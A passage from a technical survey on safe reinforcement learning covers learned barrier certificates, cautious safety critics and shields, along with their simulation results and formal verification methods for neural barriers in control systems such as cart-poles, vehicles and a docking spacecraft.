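The result of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues is the strongest of the four for an agent that will keep choosing its own actions, because it covers any policy the agent might learn. The other shields certify only that a safe continuation exists, and the agent may not take it. All four theorems rely on some data without limiting the harm done while collecting it.

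## Simulation experiments with neural barriers and safety classifiers

The theorems in the previous section apply only to systems with a finite list of states or dynamics of a convenient form. A robot with continuous positions and speeds often has neither, so researchers train a neural network to judge whether its states or actions are safe, then count the failures in a simulator. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a formula that measures its errors. The methods below differ mainly in their loss and in how the network learns which states or actions are dangerous.

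### Two conditions built into the network

Luo and Ma designed CRABS (Co-trained Barrier Certificate for Safe RL) to learn a task without violating safety constraints during training. The algorithm starts with a safe policy that earns almost no reward and repeats four steps: collect data using the current barrier to keep exploration safe, fit models of the dynamics, retrain the barrier, and improve the policy.

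A barrier certificate has to be at least 0 at the start, negative at every failure, and never turn negative along a run. CRABS meets the first two conditions by giving the barrier a fixed form:

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − B(s).

Here f is the neural network, s₀ is the starting state, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. B is a handwritten function that is about 0 in safe states and above 1 in failure states. At s₀, softplus(0) = ln 2, so h is about 0.31 whatever the network outputs. In a failure state, B alone makes h negative.

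To write B, the designer has to know the failure set but not the irrecoverable states. The version of B in the experiments has a small flaw: it is 0 at the safety limit and doesn't reach 1 until 1% beyond it, so a state just past the limit can still have h ≥ 0.

### Searching for states that break the barrier

The third condition depends on the next state, which CRABS has to predict. It trains five networks on the same data from different random starting points. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. CRABS scores an action by the worst of the five predictions:

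U(s, a) = the largest value of −h(s') over the five predicted next states s'.

If the predictions give h = 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, then U = 0.1. A positive U means at least one model predicts that the agent will leave the certified region (h ≥ 0).

The barrier's loss is the largest U over all certified states when the agent follows its policy. The third condition holds for the five models exactly when this loss is at most 0. Finding the largest value is hard because there are infinitely many states, so CRABS keeps 10,000 candidate states and moves them towards higher U with some random noise. It then changes the barrier to fix the worst cases found and resumes the search from the same candidates, a method called adversarial training. If the search doesn't find a bad state, the barrier can fail to flag an unsafe action there.

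The easiest way to reduce this loss is to certify fewer states. CRABS therefore adds a second term, called a regulariser:

0.001 × the average of max(0, h_old(s) − h(s)),

where h_old is the barrier from the previous round. The term is 0 if the new barrier is nowhere lower than the old one, in which case the certified region has not shrunk. The region can also grow as data accumulate, since the five models then agree in more places.

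CRABS accepts an action from a noisy version of its policy if U ≤ 0, trying 100 candidates before it falls back on the certified policy. (The published algorithm has U ≤ 1 at this step, which would let the agent leave the certified region, but the appendix uses 0.)

If the third condition held for the real dynamics, the agent would never fail, by induction. But the five predicted points will almost never include the exact next state, so the argument holds only if h at the real next state is no lower than its lowest value among the predicted points. Luo and Ma call the five points a coarse approximation and say they don't aim for a formal guarantee, because neither the adversarial search nor the networks' uncertainty estimates come with worst-case guarantees.

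### No violations on four small tasks

Luo and Ma tested CRABS on a motor-driven pendulum and on a cart with a pole hinged to it.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Safety limits | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Keeping the pole upright |
| Tilt | 2 | Pole within 86° of vertical | Holding the pole at about 24°, the steepest angle at which it can balance |
| Move | 4 | Pole within 11° of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Moving the cart far from the centre |
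| Swing | 4 | Pole within 86° of vertical, cart within 0.9 of the centre | Swinging the pole widely |

In the last three tasks, the best rewards lie near the safety limits, where an agent can easily overshoot. An absence of safety violations is therefore more informative here than on a task that rewards staying away from danger.

CRABS had no violations in four training runs on each task. The four methods compared with it typically had hundreds, and the earlier safe-learning methods among them needed at least 80 unsafe episodes even on the pendulum. CRABS earned a reasonable reward on every task, but soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm whose only safety measure was a penalty for violations, earned more on Move and Swing.

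The methods started with different information. CRABS, SAC and constrained policy optimization (CPO) each received a safe starting policy. Recovery RL and SQRL, which train a risk estimate in advance, instead received 40,000 recorded steps, half of them from a random policy. Luo and Ma didn't count the violations in those steps. This help favoured the other methods, so it doesn't explain why CRABS did better.

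CRABS knew the failure set from the beginning through B, while the other methods had to experience failures to learn about them, so they could hardly have had none. On Move and Swing, CRABS also started with 500 safe trajectories for training its models. Its safe starting policy came from up to 100,000 steps of ordinary SAC training, which probably included violations that aren't included in its count of zero. The comparison shows that a known failure set and a learned model can replace most of the crashes that the other methods learned from, but not that CRABS would avoid crashes with only the information SAC had.

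Luo and Ma also ran CRABS with a hand-designed barrier that they did not train. This version earned little reward and had many violations. They suggest that the backup policy sometimes had no action that would keep the agent in the certified region, which would mean that the barrier did not meet the third condition.

The method takes a lot of computation for such small systems. One run of Swing took about 60 hours on a graphics card, including 33 hours to learn the barrier. Luo and Ma limited their experiments to four dimensions because accurate models of larger systems require much more data.

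### Learning pair scores from recorded transitions

The 2025 method of He and colleagues avoids the predictive model by training a state-action barrier function on recorded transitions. Let m(s) be a safety margin that is negative exactly in failure states, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The ideal score q is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible after the pair. It satisfies

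q(s, a) = min(m(s), max over a' of q(s', a')).

For the car, the margin is d, the number of free cells. If we let the simulated car continue through the wall, the scores at (4, 2) are 3 for braking, 1 for holding speed and −2 for accelerating, the same values as in the earlier table.

The main part of the loss is the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, summed over the recorded transitions. The equation has many solutions, and He and colleagues prove that every exact solution with at least one safe pair is a valid barrier. To find the most permissive barrier, they add a term to the loss that rewards higher scores. This produced larger safe sets in the vehicle test below, but such a term also makes the network more likely to miss unsafe pairs where data are scarce.

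This loss passes information back one transition at a time, whereas some barrier losses cover several steps. If h(s') ≥ (1 − α)h(s) holds at every step, then after k steps h is at least (1 − α)ᵏ times its first value, and a multi-step loss penalises any shortfall. A crash then immediately lowers the scores of states several steps earlier. However, the loss can also lower a state's score because of bad actions taken later. If the car holds its speed three times from (4, 2), it crashes, and a three-step loss pushes h(4, 2) below 0 even though braking would have prevented the crash. The learned barrier therefore reflects the policy that produced the data, and may be much stricter than necessary for a better policy.

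He and colleagues also offer a version that learns from an expert, a controller that is safe from at least some starting states. They run the expert from many states and label a run safe if it breaks no limit and reaches a target region. The network learns q together with a second function p, which scores states. Two conditions link them:

- q(s, expert's action) ≥ β p(s), with β between 0 and 1,
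- p(s') ≥ q(s, a) for every action a.

If p(s) ≥ 0, the first condition ensures that the filter accepts the expert's action. The second ensures that any accepted action leads to another state with p ≥ 0. Training penalises violations of both conditions and rewards high values of p, which enlarges the safe set.

If neither condition is ever off by more than ε, the designer can compensate for the errors by tightening the safety limits by 2ε/(1 − β). In the experiment, ε was 0.083 and β was 0.1, which requires tightening the limits by 0.184, and He and colleagues tightened them by 0.2. But they measured ε on the samples the network was trained to fit, so the error could be larger elsewhere.

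### The vehicle test

The test vehicle has a four-dimensional state (two coordinates, speed and heading) and drives to a target among four round obstacles. He and colleagues trained the version of the barrier without an expert on a million random transitions. They tested it from 141 starting states that both it and a rival filter had marked safe. The rival filter first learned a model of the vehicle and then a barrier on states.

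The experiments apply both filters to the actions of four controllers. Two controllers steer by attraction to the target, and one of these adds repulsion from obstacles. The other two were trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm, one of them with a penalty for violations. The cost is the squared distance to the target summed over 1,000 steps, so lower is better.

| Controller | Safe runs, no filter | Safe runs, rival filter | Safe runs, state-action barrier | Cost, no filter | Cost, state-action barrier |
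|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction only | 58.2% | 79.4% | 100% | 114 | 154 |
| Attraction and repulsion | 81.6% | 80.9% | 100% | 373 | 156 |
| Learned, no penalty | 70.9% | 79.4% | 96.5% | 120 | 188 |
| Learned, with penalty | 82.3% | 89.4% | 100% | 561 | 612 |

The state-action barrier was safer than the competing method with every controller. Without a filter, the two controllers that ignore obstacles had the lowest costs, probably because they took shortcuts through the obstacles. When the controller used repulsion from obstacles, the unfiltered vehicle could get stuck. Replacing the repulsion with the barrier solved this.

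He and colleagues attribute the rival filter's weaker results to errors in its model adding to errors in its barrier. That may be right, but the rival filter had other disadvantages. It learned from predictions of only the next 20 steps, and the paper describes the extra margin of 0.2 only for the state-action barriers. A fairer test would give both filters the same margin and a longer horizon.

A third approach, model predictive control, plans many steps ahead before every action. With a horizon of 20 steps, it was also safe in every run, but it needed 33 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 2 for the barrier. Its cost was 1,196, far higher than any filtered controller's.

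The results don't include violations during data collection. He and colleagues acknowledge that collecting the transitions inevitably breaks the safety limits, so this method suits agents that can train in a simulator first.

### A margin for learning errors

The 2023 version of the method used a known model, which made it easier to study the effect of a safety margin. He and colleagues built the target barrier so that every safe state has an action with q ≥ λ, for some λ > 0. Suppose the learned score is never off by more than Δ, and the filter accepts an action when its learned score is at least λ − Δ. Two things follow:

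1. An action with a true score of at least λ has a learned score of at least λ − Δ. The filter therefore always has an action to accept.
2. Every accepted action has a true score of at least λ − 2Δ. If Δ is at most λ/2, this is at least 0, so the action is safe.

One experiment simulated a pendulum between two elastic walls, with runs starting from 551 states close to the edge of the safe set. The table shows the percentage of safe runs for a controller that imitates a planner. Without a filter, 63.5% of its runs were safe.

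| Target barrier | Score quadratic in the action | Unrestricted network |
|---|---|---|
| No margin | 70.1% | 65.2% |
| Tightened safety limits | 98.7% | 82.4% |
| Every safe state has an action with q ≥ λ | 100% | 96.9% |

The margin made far more difference than the type of network. The quadratic scores did better, although they are less flexible, because they make it easy for the computer to find the closest safe action reliably. With the unrestricted network, the computer sometimes found only a poor solution. A shield with accurate scores can therefore still fail if it doesn't find an action that passes.

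### Value functions as barriers

An ordinary learning algorithm can also learn a barrier if the reward measures safety. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023), in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*, gave the agent a reward of 1 for every safe step and ended the episode with a reward of 0 when it failed. With discount factor γ, the value of a state under the best policy is then

- 1/(1 − γ) if the state is viable,
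- (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) if the agent can take at most n more safe steps.

With γ = 0.99, a viable state has a value of 100, while a state with at most ten safe steps left has a value of at most 9.6. Any threshold R between these values separates the two kinds of state, and h = V − R is a control barrier function. If every irrecoverable state fails within about ten steps and R is halfway between 9.6 and 100, the learned value can be wrong by up to 45 without causing h to misclassify a state.

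This tolerance is smaller when failures take longer to occur. A state with 200 safe steps left has a value of 86.6, so the tolerance falls to 6.7. Tan and colleagues used R = 50 in their experiments, so any state with at least 69 safe steps left would count as viable, even if a crash is certain afterwards. The tolerance also applies to every state, so the proof fails if the error exceeds it in even one.

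They trained a standard network for two million steps to balance a pole on a cart. The usual loss compares V(s) with the reward plus γV(s'). Tan and colleagues added three devices:

- a bounded output, which keeps V between 0 and 100,
- a second loss on sampled failure states, where the correct value is known to be 0,
- varied starting states, so that the network learns about more situations.

The second loss matters because episodes end at the first failure, so the agent never sees most of the failure set.

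To evaluate the barrier itself, they sampled states and computed its validity (the share of states where the barrier conditions hold) and its coverage (the share it marks safe). They also used the barrier as a shield for a policy that acts at random. They trained all three networks in the table with varied starting states.

| Network | Score of its own best policy (maximum 500) | Validity | Coverage | Steps survived by the random policy |
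|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 493 | 48% | 77% | 9 |
| Bounded output | 500 | 75% | 48% | 21 |
| Loss on failure states | 465 | 60% | 60% | 21 |

The standard network balanced the pole almost perfectly when it chose the actions itself, but when it was used as a shield, the random policy lasted only nine steps. A shield has to evaluate dangerous states accurately. A good policy rarely enters those states, so its score is a poor measure of how well the network evaluates them.

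Combining the bounded output with the loss on failure states raised validity to nearly 100%, but even with the best network, at least one of the 100 test episodes was unsafe. Such failures can occur even when average validity is high, because each episode has many steps. If an agent had a 0.1% chance at each step of meeting a state where the barrier is wrong, it would meet at least one in 39% of 500-step episodes.

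Tan and colleagues also trained barriers for three simulated walking robots, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant, from recorded data alone. They compared recordings of random actions, expert actions, and actions of mixed skill. The random recordings gave the best shield on two of the three robots. Expert data contain few of the situations that a random policy gets into, so a network trained on expert data has to extrapolate to them.

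### Critics biased towards caution

In reinforcement learning, a network that estimates the value of actions is called a critic. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained one to estimate the probability of failure and deliberately pushed its estimates up. Their critic learns only from a signal that says whether the agent has failed. Its loss is

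α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's actions) + ½ × (average squared error).

The squared error compares each estimate with a target computed from the next step. The first term is smaller when Q is high for the actions the policy would choose and low for the recorded ones. Minimising it therefore raises the estimated risk of actions that the policy favours but that are rare in the data.

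We can work out the effect for a critic that is a simple table. In a given state, let π be the probability that the policy chooses an action, β its share of the recorded actions, and T its target. The loss is lowest at

Q = T + α(π/β − 1).

Suppose every action has a target of 10% and α is 0.05.

| Action | Policy's probability π | Share of the data β | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% |
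| B | 20% | 40% | 7.5% |
| C | 20% | 40% | 7.5% |

The average estimate, weighted by the policy, is 15%, so the critic overestimates risk on average. But it underestimates the risk of B and C, which the policy chooses less often than they appear in the data. The agent draws 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk, so it tends to pick actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

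An action passes if its estimated risk is at most

(1 − γ) × (tolerated failure rate − failure rate in the previous round).

If the agent has recently failed more often than the designer tolerates, this threshold is negative. No probability can meet it, so the agent takes the action with the lowest estimated probability. With a tolerance of zero, a single failure in the previous round is enough to cause this.

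Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. Two involved driving through a maze with traps, two involved pushing a block with a robot arm, and one involved walking with Laikago, a four-legged robot with 18 degrees of freedom. They ran each task four times with a tolerated failure rate of 3%. The method reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-exploration methods, while earning similar or higher reward.

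This comparison is fairly even because every method learned about failure from experience, and on the walking task all of them began with a controller that could already stand. One of the competing methods also used a safety critic, but it measured uncertainty with a group of networks instead of raising the estimates. Both critics eventually brought failures close to zero, but the critic with raised estimates did so much earlier.

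Failures still occurred with the tolerance set to zero, mostly early in training when the critic was inaccurate. The paper also proves an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but one term in the bound includes the factor γ/(1 − γ)², which is 9,900 at γ = 0.99. The theorem therefore guarantees little unless each update is tiny or the cautious bias cancels that term.

### Training the safety critic first

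When a critic has to learn from failures, researchers can generate them in a simulator before the real task begins. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, first train a safety policy and its critics in this way. They then freeze both and train a second policy to reach chosen positions. At each step, the critics estimate whether the safety policy could still prevent a failure after the proposed action. If their confidence is too low, the safety policy takes over.

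One critic is based on how many steps the safety policy needs to return to a stable state. This number is finite for recoverable states and infinite for the others, but a neural network smooths out the jump, so some irrecoverable states get scores that make them look recoverable. To correct this, a second critic learns how close the agent will come to failure, which changes more gradually. Both critics estimate a distribution of outcomes instead of an average, so the switch can depend on, for example, the worst 10%.

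Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested the method on a cart-pole system and a simulated Skydio X2 drone. In both, the agent fails if it acts randomly or does nothing. The agent learned to reach a substantial part of the goal space and made far fewer mistakes than ordinary methods for learning to reach goals.

This result covers only the second phase. The safety policy may fail any number of times during its own training, since those failures happen in a simulator that can reset the robot anywhere. The method also assumes that the dynamics are the same everywhere, so that a drone that learns to stay level in one place can do so in another.

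### Remembering past catastrophes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) introduces ShieldPPO, which adds a record of catastrophic actions to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. When an action turns out to be catastrophic, the agent stores the state-action pair in a table and never takes that action in that state again. Several agents can share one table, so each catastrophe has to happen only once for the whole group.

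In a small test environment, ShieldPPO took fewer catastrophic actions and earned a higher average return than PPO and several safe-learning methods. The advantage was largest when agents shared their experience or learned a series of tasks in the same environment.

The table never flags a safe pair, but it misses every unsafe pair that no agent has tried. It also relies on the strong assumption that the agent learns at once which action was fatal. If the car received only a crash signal, the table would eventually block all three actions at (1, 3) but would still allow the fatal acceleration at (4, 2). The barrier-learner of Castellano and colleagues passes that information back to the earlier action, but ShieldPPO doesn't. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that experts or a simulator could identify the fatal action afterwards, as investigators do after aviation accidents.

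A table is also useless for continuous states, because an agent almost never returns to exactly the same state. Shperberg and colleagues therefore describe, but don't test, a classifier S(s, a) that estimates the probability that a pair is safe. Training it would maximise

average of log S over pairs outside the table + average of log(1 − S) over pairs in the table.

The two averages have equal weight even if catastrophes are rare, which makes the classifier cautious. If 1 in 1,000 pairs is catastrophic, the best classifier gives S below one half to every pair whose risk is above 1 in 1,000. However, training treats every pair outside the table as safe, including unsafe pairs that no agent has tried, so the classifier learns to miss them. Shperberg and colleagues note that such a classifier could also let an agent repeat a known mistake, and they suggest keeping the table alongside it.

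### Comparing the results

| Method | Safety | Reward | Help in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRABS (Luo and Ma) | No violations in 16 training runs | Reasonable, but below SAC on two of four tasks | Safe policy, known failure set, 500 safe trajectories on two tasks |
| Recovery RL and SQRL, in the same tests | At least 80 unsafe episodes even on the pendulum | Faster than SAC on Move, failed to learn Swing | 40,000 recorded steps |
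| State-action barrier, 2025 (He and colleagues) | 96.5% to 100% of test runs safe, training violations not counted | Cost up with three controllers, down with one | A million random transitions, known safety margin |
| Value function (Tan and colleagues) | Some of 100 test episodes unsafe, training violations not counted | Not measured behind the shield | Known failure set, varied starting states |
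| Cautious critic (Bharadhwaj and colleagues) | Up to 50% fewer failures in training than earlier methods | Similar or better | Standing controller on the walking task |
| Pretrained critics (Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues) | Far fewer mistakes than ordinary goal-reaching methods, pretraining not counted | Reached much of the goal space | Unlimited failures in a simulator |
| ShieldPPO (Shperberg and colleagues) | Fewer catastrophic actions than PPO | Higher than PPO | Immediate label for every fatal action |

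The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tasks differ and some counts start only after the most dangerous part of training. The comparison between the cautious critic and its competitors comes closest to being fair, since every method had the same information, and it also had the most modest result.

In higher dimensions, these methods reduce failures or move them into a simulator. CRABS trained without violations only on tasks with up to four dimensions. The cautious critic worked on the four-legged robot, but with failures along the way. The 2026 kernel method of Majumdar and colleagues had no violations in its final test on the robot Ant, but it had many during training. In the 2025 drone experiment, the agent rarely made mistakes while learning to reach its goals, but it relied on a safety policy already trained in a simulator.

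### What a count of zero can show

Four runs without a violation are weak evidence that violations are rare. By the earlier formula for clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a run includes a violation is 53%. Pooling all 16 CRABS runs lowers the bound to 17%, if we treat the four tasks as one population. Lowering it to 1% would again take 299 clean runs.

We can't count the episodes in a training run as independent trials, because the policy, the models and the barrier change from one episode to the next, and all the episodes share the same random starting point. An early episode is also weak evidence about a later one, in which the agent may have learned to work closer to the limit.

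Tests of a finished barrier are easier to interpret. With 141 safe runs out of 141, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2.1%, and with 551 out of 551 it is 0.5%. But these bounds apply only to similar starting states, the same simulator and the same controller. In the vehicle test, for example, the same barrier had no failures with three controllers but failed in five of 141 runs with a fourth, from starting states it had classified as safe. The barrier had the same unsafe gaps in every test, but the first three controllers had not led the vehicle into them.

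## Computer-checked proofs about trained barriers

A test finds a flaw in a barrier only if some run reaches a state where the barrier fails. A solver can check every state in a region, including those that no run has visited. If it proves that none of them breaks the barrier conditions, the guarantee is as strong as the one from the earlier induction proof for the car, but it applies only to the trained network that was checked.

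### Turning a condition into a search

The third barrier condition requires every state with h(s) ≥ 0 to lead only to states with h(s') ≥ 0. To check it, a program searches for an exception, a state with

h(s) ≥ 0 and h(s') < 0.

Suppose training produces the barrier h = d − v for a car that always brakes. Braking takes the car from (d, v) to (d − v + 1, v − 1), where h is d − 2v + 2. Every state with v ≤ d < 2v − 2 is therefore an exception, because h is nonnegative before braking and negative after. At (3, 3), for example, h falls from 0 to −1.

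For a neural network the formulas are too long to solve by hand, so researchers use a satisfiability solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that none exist. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, x), so each unit has two cases. The query contains the barrier network twice, once for s and once for s', and the policy network once. With 60 units in the barrier and 40 in the policy, the query has 160 units and about 10⁴⁸ combinations of cases. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but no known method is fast on every network.

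In continuous time there is no next state, so the program looks for a state on the edge, h = 0, where h is not rising. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2021) did this in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* for a car that has to follow a straight line. The state consisted of the car's distance from the line and its angle to it. The controller had 5 hidden neurons and the barrier had 10. Training both took about 26 seconds, and verifying them with the solver took another 8.

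The first pair of networks met the conditions at the sampled points but did not pass verification. The proof succeeded once training required h to rise at a rate of at least 0.01 near the edge. This margin helps the condition hold between the samples as well.

### Training on counterexamples

An exception found by the solver is called a counterexample, and it can serve as training data:

1. Train the barrier until it meets the conditions at every training state.
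2. Search for a counterexample with the solver.
3. If there is one, add it and some nearby states to the training data and return to step 1. If the solver proves that there is none, stop.

A counterexample shows that the barrier is inconsistent, but not that the state is unsafe. From (3, 3) the braking car moves to (1, 2) and then stops safely, so the best correction is to raise h at (1, 2). The state (4, 4) is also a counterexample, but from there the car moves to (1, 3) and crashes, so h must be lowered at (4, 4). Training may wrongly lower h at (3, 3) as well, which would remove that counterexample but create a false alarm.

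With finitely many states, the loop must end if step 1 always succeeds, because each counterexample is a new state. With continuous states, the loop may never end, because there can be infinitely many counterexamples and correcting the barrier in one place can break it in another. The loop also can't succeed if the network is too small to represent a valid barrier, or if the policy is unsafe and no certificate exists, as with the car that holds its speed from (4, 2).

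Even a single query can take too long or give an unclear answer. The solver dReal handles functions such as sines and exponentials, but only up to a numerical tolerance. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that dReal's counterexamples may therefore not be real. But when dReal reports that there are none, the proof is valid.

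### A verified controller for docking a spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies the loop to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state has two position variables and two velocity variables, and the speed limit gets lower as the craft approaches its target.

They first trained controllers of seven sizes by ordinary reinforcement learning and simulated 4,000 runs with each. Most learned to dock reliably, but safety varied erratically. A network with two layers of 32 neurons was safe in 5% of runs, and one with two layers of 64 was safe in all of them.

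For the proof they used a controller with two hidden layers of 20 neurons and a certificate V with two layers of 30. Here low values are safe, the opposite of h. The certificate must meet three conditions:

- V ≤ 1 in every starting state.
- V > 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state with V ≤ 1 outside the docking zone, one step either lowers V by at least 10⁻⁷ or takes the craft into the zone.

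The third condition keeps V at or below 1 until the craft docks, so the craft stays safe. It also ensures that the craft will dock, because V has a lowest value and can't fall forever. A function that falls along every run in this way is called a Lyapunov function. The proof guarantees little about how soon the craft docks, since V could take ten million steps to fall by 1.

Each round of the loop retrained the controller along with the certificate, so the proof applies to the final controller and not to the one that reinforcement learning produced.

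Mandal and colleagues tried five square starting areas, the smallest extending 1 metre from the target in each direction and the largest 5 metres. They did five runs for each area, with a limit of 12 hours per run. A plain certificate succeeded in one of the 25 runs. They then fixed the value of V by hand in the docking zone and in the unsafe states, much as CRABS fixed part of its barrier. This version succeeded in all five runs for the 2-metre area, taking 1.9 hours on average, in two of five for the 3-metre area, and in none for the larger areas.

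A chain of controllers extended the range. The first brings the craft from a small area to the dock, the second brings it from a larger area into the region certified for the first, and so on. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away and took 5.7 hours to build, counting only the fastest of five runs at each stage.

### Bounds for whole regions

A program can bound the network's output over a whole region of states instead of searching for an exact counterexample. It starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each neuron, layer by layer. If the lower bound on h(s') is at least 0, the condition holds throughout the region.

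The bounds can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two neurons both output x, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but the neurons' ranges only show that it lies between −1 and 1. Splitting the region in half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5 in each half. Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. In this example, the bounds on both neurons are x itself, so the difference is exactly 0.

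*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to the network's slopes, which the continuous-time condition requires. For each region, the bounds can prove that the condition holds, prove that it fails, or be inconclusive. If they are inconclusive, the program splits the region and tries again. Each row of the table is a separate verification task.

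| Neurons per hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | no comparison |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | no comparison |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times as fast on the two tasks that dReal finished. But network size alone doesn't predict the time, since networks with two layers of 64 took from under 2 seconds to 36 minutes. The program had to split most finely where h or the quantity in the condition was close to zero. If the condition holds with no slack, splitting may never prove it. The condition has no slack for the car's own h, because braking keeps h exactly constant.

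*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the bounds into training. The loss measures the worst value that the bounds allow over whole sets of states. Reaching zero loss therefore proves that the barrier certificate is valid, whereas zero loss on sampled points, as in the 2021 work, leaves the states between them unchecked. One training run replaces the cycle of training and verification, although the loss is not guaranteed to reach zero.

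### Checking every linear piece

A ReLU network divides the states into pieces and is exactly linear on each one. In continuous time only the pieces that meet the edge of the safe region matter. Ren and colleagues go through them as follows:

1. Pick one point where h is positive and one where it is negative, and repeatedly halve the line between them to find a piece on the edge.
2. Move to each neighbouring piece that also contains part of the edge, until there are no new ones.
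3. In each piece, check that the system never moves in a direction that lowers h at the edge.

A barrier provably passes this test exactly when the system can't leave the region h ≥ 0. The method can therefore also prove that a barrier is wrong, whereas a barrier may fail a test based on loose bounds only because the bounds are too wide. Step 2 assumes that the edge is connected.

The time depends heavily on both the number of state variables and the number of neurons.

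| State variables | Neurons per hidden layer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64, 64 | 216 s |
| 3 | 64, 64 | 500 s |
| 3 | 96, 96 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 | 16, 16 | 525 s |
| 4 | 24, 24 | 6.3 hours |
| 6 | 8, 8 | 348 s |
| 6 | 12, 12 | 8.6 hours |

In six dimensions, adding eight neurons made the check take about 90 times as long. One remedy is to train barriers that are easier to check. *SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and Qin, 2024) does this by adding a term to the loss that reduces the number of pieces along the edge. In simulations, this made verification much more efficient without making the barriers worse.

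### Checking a grid

The methods above need a formula for the dynamics. A grid check can work with only a simulator if the designer knows a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change.

Let g(s) be the value of h one step after s, and suppose that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. If we divide a unit square of states into cells with sides of 0.1, no point in a cell is more than 0.05√2, or about 0.071, from its centre. So if g is at least 0.071L at the centre, it is at least 0 everywhere in the cell. If every cell that might contain a state with h ≥ 0 passes this check, the third condition holds.

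With 10 cells along each axis, the grid grows from 100 cells in the square to a million in a six-dimensional cube. Each cell's corners are also further from its centre in six dimensions (0.05√6, or about 0.122), so each cell needs a larger margin. Keeping the margin at 0.071L would require 18 cells along each axis, or about 34 million in total.

The steepest slope found by sampling can't serve as the Lipschitz constant L, because the function may be steeper between the samples. A safe value usually comes from multiplying upper bounds on the slopes of the barrier, the dynamics and the policy, which tends to overestimate L. If the value is twice as large as necessary, the cells must be half as wide, so a six-dimensional grid needs 64 times as many cells.

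### Using the order of states

Most of the cells are unnecessary if the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. The car is monotone if we record its position instead of its distance to the wall, because under the same action, a car that starts further forward and faster never ends up further back or slower.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) proves that a safe monotone system always has a monotone barrier, provided that raising a variable never makes an unsafe state safe. Checking a box of states then requires only two corners. If the safest corner is in the certified region, the check requires the successor of the most dangerous corner to be there too. The certificates can also use K-step lookahead instead of one-step, which often allows larger boxes.

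They compared the method with Fossil 2.0, a tool based on counterexamples, and with a Lipschitz grid on a model of interacting populations.

| State variables | Fossil 2.0 | Lipschitz grid | Monotone method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 s | 86 s, 1 million samples | 5.2 s, 9 samples |
| 3 | no result in 12 hours | no result in 12 hours, 64 million samples | 6.2 s, 10 samples |
| 50 | no result in 12 hours | out of memory | 6.6 s, 57 samples |
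| 100 | no result in 12 hours | out of memory | 10.1 s, 107 samples |

Ren and colleagues checked barriers in six dimensions, though they did not also have to find them, so the failures at three variables don't mark a general limit. But Alavi and colleagues certified systems far larger than any the other methods have handled: a traffic model with 1,000 variables in 9 minutes and a network of 13,659 oscillators in 13 minutes.

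Every sample count in these comparisons equals n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. That is about what three simulated runs of K steps, plus one point per variable, would require. For the traffic model, K was 50,000. Three runs are probably enough only because these systems settle into predictable behaviour. With K limited to 1, even a traffic model with two variables needed 103,000 boxes. Training can also fail to find a certificate, and none of these controllers was trained by reinforcement learning on a reward.

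### What a proof covers

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) stresses that a policy's correctness depends on its interaction with the environment over time, so checking the network alone is not enough. A proof about a barrier therefore depends on everything in the query. For the docking spacecraft, this includes:

- the exact weights of the controller and the certificate,
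- a model of the motion with a mass of 12 kilograms, limited thrust and a simplified description of the orbit,
- a fixed time between control decisions,
- the chosen sets of starting, docking and unsafe states.

If the real craft is heavier or starts outside the chosen area, the proof does not apply. The proof also covers the state only at each decision, so the craft could in principle briefly break the speed limit between decisions. Within these restrictions, the proof rules out misses, but like any barrier certificate, it does not rule out false alarms.

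Further training of the policy also invalidates the proof, even if the barrier stays the same. Producing a new certificate after every update is rarely practical. The certificate for the 2-metre docking area took 1.9 hours, and at that rate certifying 1,000 updates would take about 80 days.

A proof about a control barrier function, such as those Vertovec and colleagues verify, avoids this problem because it isn't tied to one policy. The policy can keep learning as long as the barrier and dynamics don't change and a shield enforces the barrier condition.

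### Measuring violations during training

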